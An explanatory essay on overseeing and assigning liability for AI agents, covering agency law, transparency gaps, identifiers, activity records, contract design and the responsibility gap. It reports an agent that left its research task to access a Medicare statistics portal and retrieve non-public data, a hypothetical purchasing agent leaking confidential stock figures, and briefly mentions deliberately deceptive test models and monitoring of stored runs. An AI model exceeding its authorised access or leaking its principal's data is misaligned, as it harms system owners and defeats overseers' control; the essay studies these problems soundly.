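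Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to treating AI agents like human agents at all. They regard agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both. One way is the application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. The hospital's ordering program, with its approved list, works this way.

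This is stronger than anything an employer can do to an employee, but it covers only what passes through the interface in a fixed form. Stock figures leave the hospital in ordinary sentences, so it doesn't cover them. The hospital could withhold the figures from the agent, but the agent would then order too early or too late. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science.

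AI agents also differ from employees because another company, the developer, knows what data it trained the model on, can read the reasoning that the model writes down, and can change the weights. Nobody can read an employee's thoughts or alter her character overnight. Researchers can also run experiments on models that nobody could run on people. In one that Kolt describes, they deliberately built deceptive models to see whether safety measures would work on them. The developer can therefore see much of what is hidden from the hospital, though written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its decision.

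### What users, vendors and developers can see

Suppose the hospital rents its agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The three organisations see roughly the following:

| | Before an act | During the act | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Published documents and the results of its own trials | Whatever the vendor's screens show | Orders, invoices, deliveries, and any records that the vendor shares |
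| Vendor | Its own instructions, tools and tests | The agent's use of tools on the vendor's system | The records it kept |
| Model developer | The training data, unpublished test results and the weights | The text going through the model, if the developer runs it | The records it kept, but usually not whether the gloves arrived |

Even if all three cooperated perfectly, they would have to combine their records to understand one order. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of knowledge in HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every setting where customers will use their agents, and customers can't inspect the underlying model.

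The index covers 30 widely used agents as they were at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for 45 items of public information about each, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. For agents sold to businesses, about two thirds of these entries were empty.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
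|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 |
| Detailed record of actions, with the agent's reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without details of tool use | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

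A developer with an empty entry may still have run the tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and what developers told them, and just four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A vendor might share unpublished test results with a hospital. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so a specialised purchasing agent wouldn't appear in it. The figures still matter for adverse selection. A buyer could treat silence as a warning if most vendors published their results, but 25 out of 30 publish nothing, so the buyer learns little from silence about whether an agent is good or bad.

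Only four of the agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This omission is serious for an adaptive agent because a report on the model leaves out the agent's tools and notes.

### Identifiers and activity records

If a supplier claims that the hospital's agent promised to buy 10,000 masks, the hospital must first establish whether the message came from its agent. Kolt recommends *agent identifiers*, which show that an AI agent took part in an activity, along with continuous monitoring and stored activity records.

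Identifiers are still uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had published stable details, such as network addresses, that websites could use to recognise them. Six others resembled human visitors because they presented themselves to websites as an ordinary browser on an ordinary connection. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, for not identifying itself.

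OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had the strongest identifier in the index. It digitally signs every request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against OpenAI's published key. A valid signature confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. On its own, it doesn't show whether the user authorised the request, which a supplier would want to know before reserving 10,000 masks.

An activity record can also help show why an agent acted as it did. If the record contains the agent's weights, persistent state and input at a given moment, along with the random draws, the hospital can rerun the decision with one note deleted and see whether the action changes. If the agent stops revealing stock figures once the note about fast replies is gone, the hospital has good evidence that the note caused the disclosure. The hospital could not run this test with a record of only the messages,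 or with a complete record if the developer had since withdrawn the old weights.

Somebody also has to find the records that show a breach. Suppose a developer has a billion stored runs, 100 of which contain a serious breach. It searches them with a program that catches 99 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless runs. The program flags 99 breaches and about 10,000 harmless runs, so about 1 per cent of the flagged runs contain a breach.

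### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long it can take to find such a record. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, and that was supposed to be researching medical spending, got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mostly from government documents described in the Australian Computer Society's article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* is the source for the report of 15 September.

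| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent gains access and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
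| 14 September | They begin to check whether the report is correct |
| 15 September | The agency informs the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

Albanese gave the date of access as 18 June. He said the authorities did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

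OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so the usual divisions between companies did not limit what it could observe. It had stored the run, yet up to 54 days passed before its security team documented the incident. As with the misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic, the company best placed to observe the agent did not know at the time what the agent was doing.

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident before it told the agency, and Albanese called the manner of OpenAI's notification unacceptable. The agency appears to have learned of the access only from OpenAI's email. Better monitoring would have shortened the earlier delay but not necessarily the delay in telling the agency, which depended on OpenAI deciding to tell someone and having a suitable person to tell.

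### Learning what an agent believes from its choices

A principal who can't inspect an agent may still be able to learn about it by changing what it gets paid for. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study an agent whose beliefs about the effects of its actions may be wrong. The principal knows the true effects but not what the agent believes. A contract in their model promises payments that depend on what happens, and the principal learns in rounds:

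1. List a finite number of possible agents, each with different beliefs, and treat them as equally likely.
2. Draw one at random, according to the current probabilities.
3. Work out the cheapest contract that would lead this agent to do what is best for the principal.
4. Offer the contract, watch what the real agent does, and pay what the contract promised.
5. Raise the probability of every listed agent that would have acted this way, lower the others, and return to step 2.

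Step 5 applies Bayes' rule, as in inverse reward design. Only the agent's choices count as evidence here, because their outcomes depend on the true effects, which the principal already knows.

In an invented example, the hospital pays a delivery company's agent a bonus for each delivery that arrives on time. Careful tracking costs the agent $10 more than quick tracking and raises the chance of on-time delivery from 60 to 90 per cent. An agent that believes this expects to gain 0.3 times the bonus by tracking carefully, so it will track carefully for any bonus above $33.33. The hospital considers only the first two kinds of agent in the table.

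| Chance of punctual delivery with careful tracking, as the agent sees it | Lowest bonus that makes it worthwhile | With a $34 bonus | With a $101 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $34 | Careful | Careful |
| 70% | $101 | Quick | Careful |
| 78% (not on the hospital's list) | $56 | Quick | Careful |

A bonus of $101 works for both listed agents, so the hospital learns nothing from it and may overpay for years. With a $34 bonus, the hospital would find out which agent it has in one round. The procedure therefore draws an agent at random instead of always choosing a bonus that works for both.

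The last row shows what can go wrong with a finite list. The agent responds to $34 with quick tracking, and the hospital wrongly concludes that the agent must be the 70 per cent kind. From then on the hospital offers $101, although $56 would be enough. The agent then tracks carefully, which seems to confirm the hospital's conclusion.

Yılmaz and colleagues tested the procedure in small simulated worlds with five states and three actions, using lists of 300 possible agents. When the true agent was on the list and each round had three steps, the principal consistently identified it. With one step per round, some wrong candidates kept a positive probability because the agent never reached the situations where they would have behaved differently from it. When the researchers removed the true agent from the list but left a very similar one, the principal no longer settled on a single candidate,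 and even small errors about the agent's beliefs could noticeably change its payments and losses.

The method solves a hidden-information problem by assuming no hidden action. The principal sees everything the agent does, knows the agent's cost for each action, and can rely on the agent to choose whatever seems best given its beliefs. Yılmaz and colleagues leave unobserved actions for later work. They also treat the agent's beliefs as fixed, whereas the purchasing agent's beliefs change with its notes.

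The purchasing agent also doesn't work for money, but the hospital could still borrow the idea by varying its instructions. It might tell the agent that a day's delay costs $50, then $200, and see when the agent switches to a faster supplier. That would reveal something about how the agent expects suppliers to behave, as long as the hospital has thought of the right explanation for the agent's choices.

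### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2022) describes how principals can sometimes improve their position without learning anything about their agents. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The paper's improvements are safe because they don't depend on a forecast of what the agents will choose.

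In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, there is a war. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other side does. The countries can therefore predict that both representatives will arm, but not whether they will demand the desert.

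The countries can agree to change their instructions. Each tells its representative to choose only between demanding and refraining without an army. If both make a demand, the countries will settle the matter peacefully, but the representatives must evaluate that result as if it were a war. With illustrative payoffs, Aliceland's first, the countries get the following:

| What the representatives do | Original instructions | New instructions |
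|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 (settlement) |
| Only Aliceland's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives still treat a double demand as worth −3 to each side, so they face the same choice as before. If they also make the same decisions as before, every row is at least as good for both countries. If each demands the desert a third of the time, independently of the other, there would have been a war in one case in nine, and each country gains 4/9 on average. If they would never both have demanded it, neither country gains or loses.

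The result depends on these assumptions:

- Both countries can see the instructions and bind their representatives to them. Otherwise, one could secretly tell its representative to arm.
- The representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such an option doesn't affect their other choices.
- When two situations differ only in the names of the options, the representatives play them in the same way.

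The hospital and a supplier could try something similar. Suppose deliveries stop whenever both agents insist on their own price. The hospital and the supplier could agree to have a mediator set the price in such cases, but instruct both agents to negotiate as if deliveries would stop.

The third assumption is the doubtful one for language models, whose choices can depend on wording. Memory makes it more doubtful, because after a few months the supplier's agent might note that disputes go to a mediator and do no harm, and start to insist more often. If the hospital's agent keeps giving way as often as before, the hospital will sometimes get 0 where it would have got 1. The change in instructions would then have made the hospital worse off.

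The hospital could at least test this assumption by giving its agent many negotiations in both versions and comparing how often the agent insists. This is much easier than forecasting the negotiations themselves, although the hospital would have to repeat the test as the agent's notes accumulated. Finding such improvements can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions about the representatives, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

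### The responsibility gap

The hospital could not have learned from any of these methods that its agent would reveal stock levels. If a supplier uses the figures to raise its prices just before the gloves run out, somebody has to bear the loss. It may seem unfair to blame anyone, because neither the programmers nor the hospital told the agent to reveal the figures.

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is fair only if they can predict and control the machine. With machines that learn in use, he argued, they can't do so even in principle, so they can't fairly be held responsible for the results. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

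One reply is that choosing to use an unpredictable machine is itself a reason to hold someone responsible for what it does. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden knows it is dangerous, even if she doesn't know whom it will bite or when. Similarly, people at the hospital could have foreseen that an agent that had access to confidential figures and learned from suppliers' reactions might reveal some of those figures, even though they couldn't have foreseen the message about gloves in May.

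Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly one describes it. "Something will go wrong" is foreseeable for almost any undertaking, including hiring a human buyer, so foreseeing that much can't be enough for blame. "The agent may disclose confidential figures" is specific enough that the hospital could have done something about it. A kind of harm that nobody had imagined would be foreseeable only under the broadest description, and Matthias's argument keeps more of its force in that case.

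The reply also supports a duty to compensate victims more strongly than it supports moral blame. The law in many countries already makes people pay for harm caused by some dangerous activities, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American agency law makes a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, but only if harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. A practical reason to agree with him is that if ignorance were an excuse, companies would have a reason not to look at what their agents do. Oliver similarly argues that if operators were liable only for programs they controlled closely, they could escape liability by controlling them less.

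Some people accept the responsibility without waiting for the law. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company whose software sometimes quoted customers the wrong price. He honoured the prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

That was easy to settle because one person had set up the software and ran the business. The hospital's agent involves three organisations, and each chose to take part. The developer released the model, the vendor gave it memory and tools, and the hospital gave it the stock figures. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. The hospital could have withheld the figures, but it may have chosen the agent without any published safety results. The vendor could have tested how the agent's memory affected its discretion. On this view, several parties are responsible for the leak,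 and the dispute is about how much of the liability each should bear.
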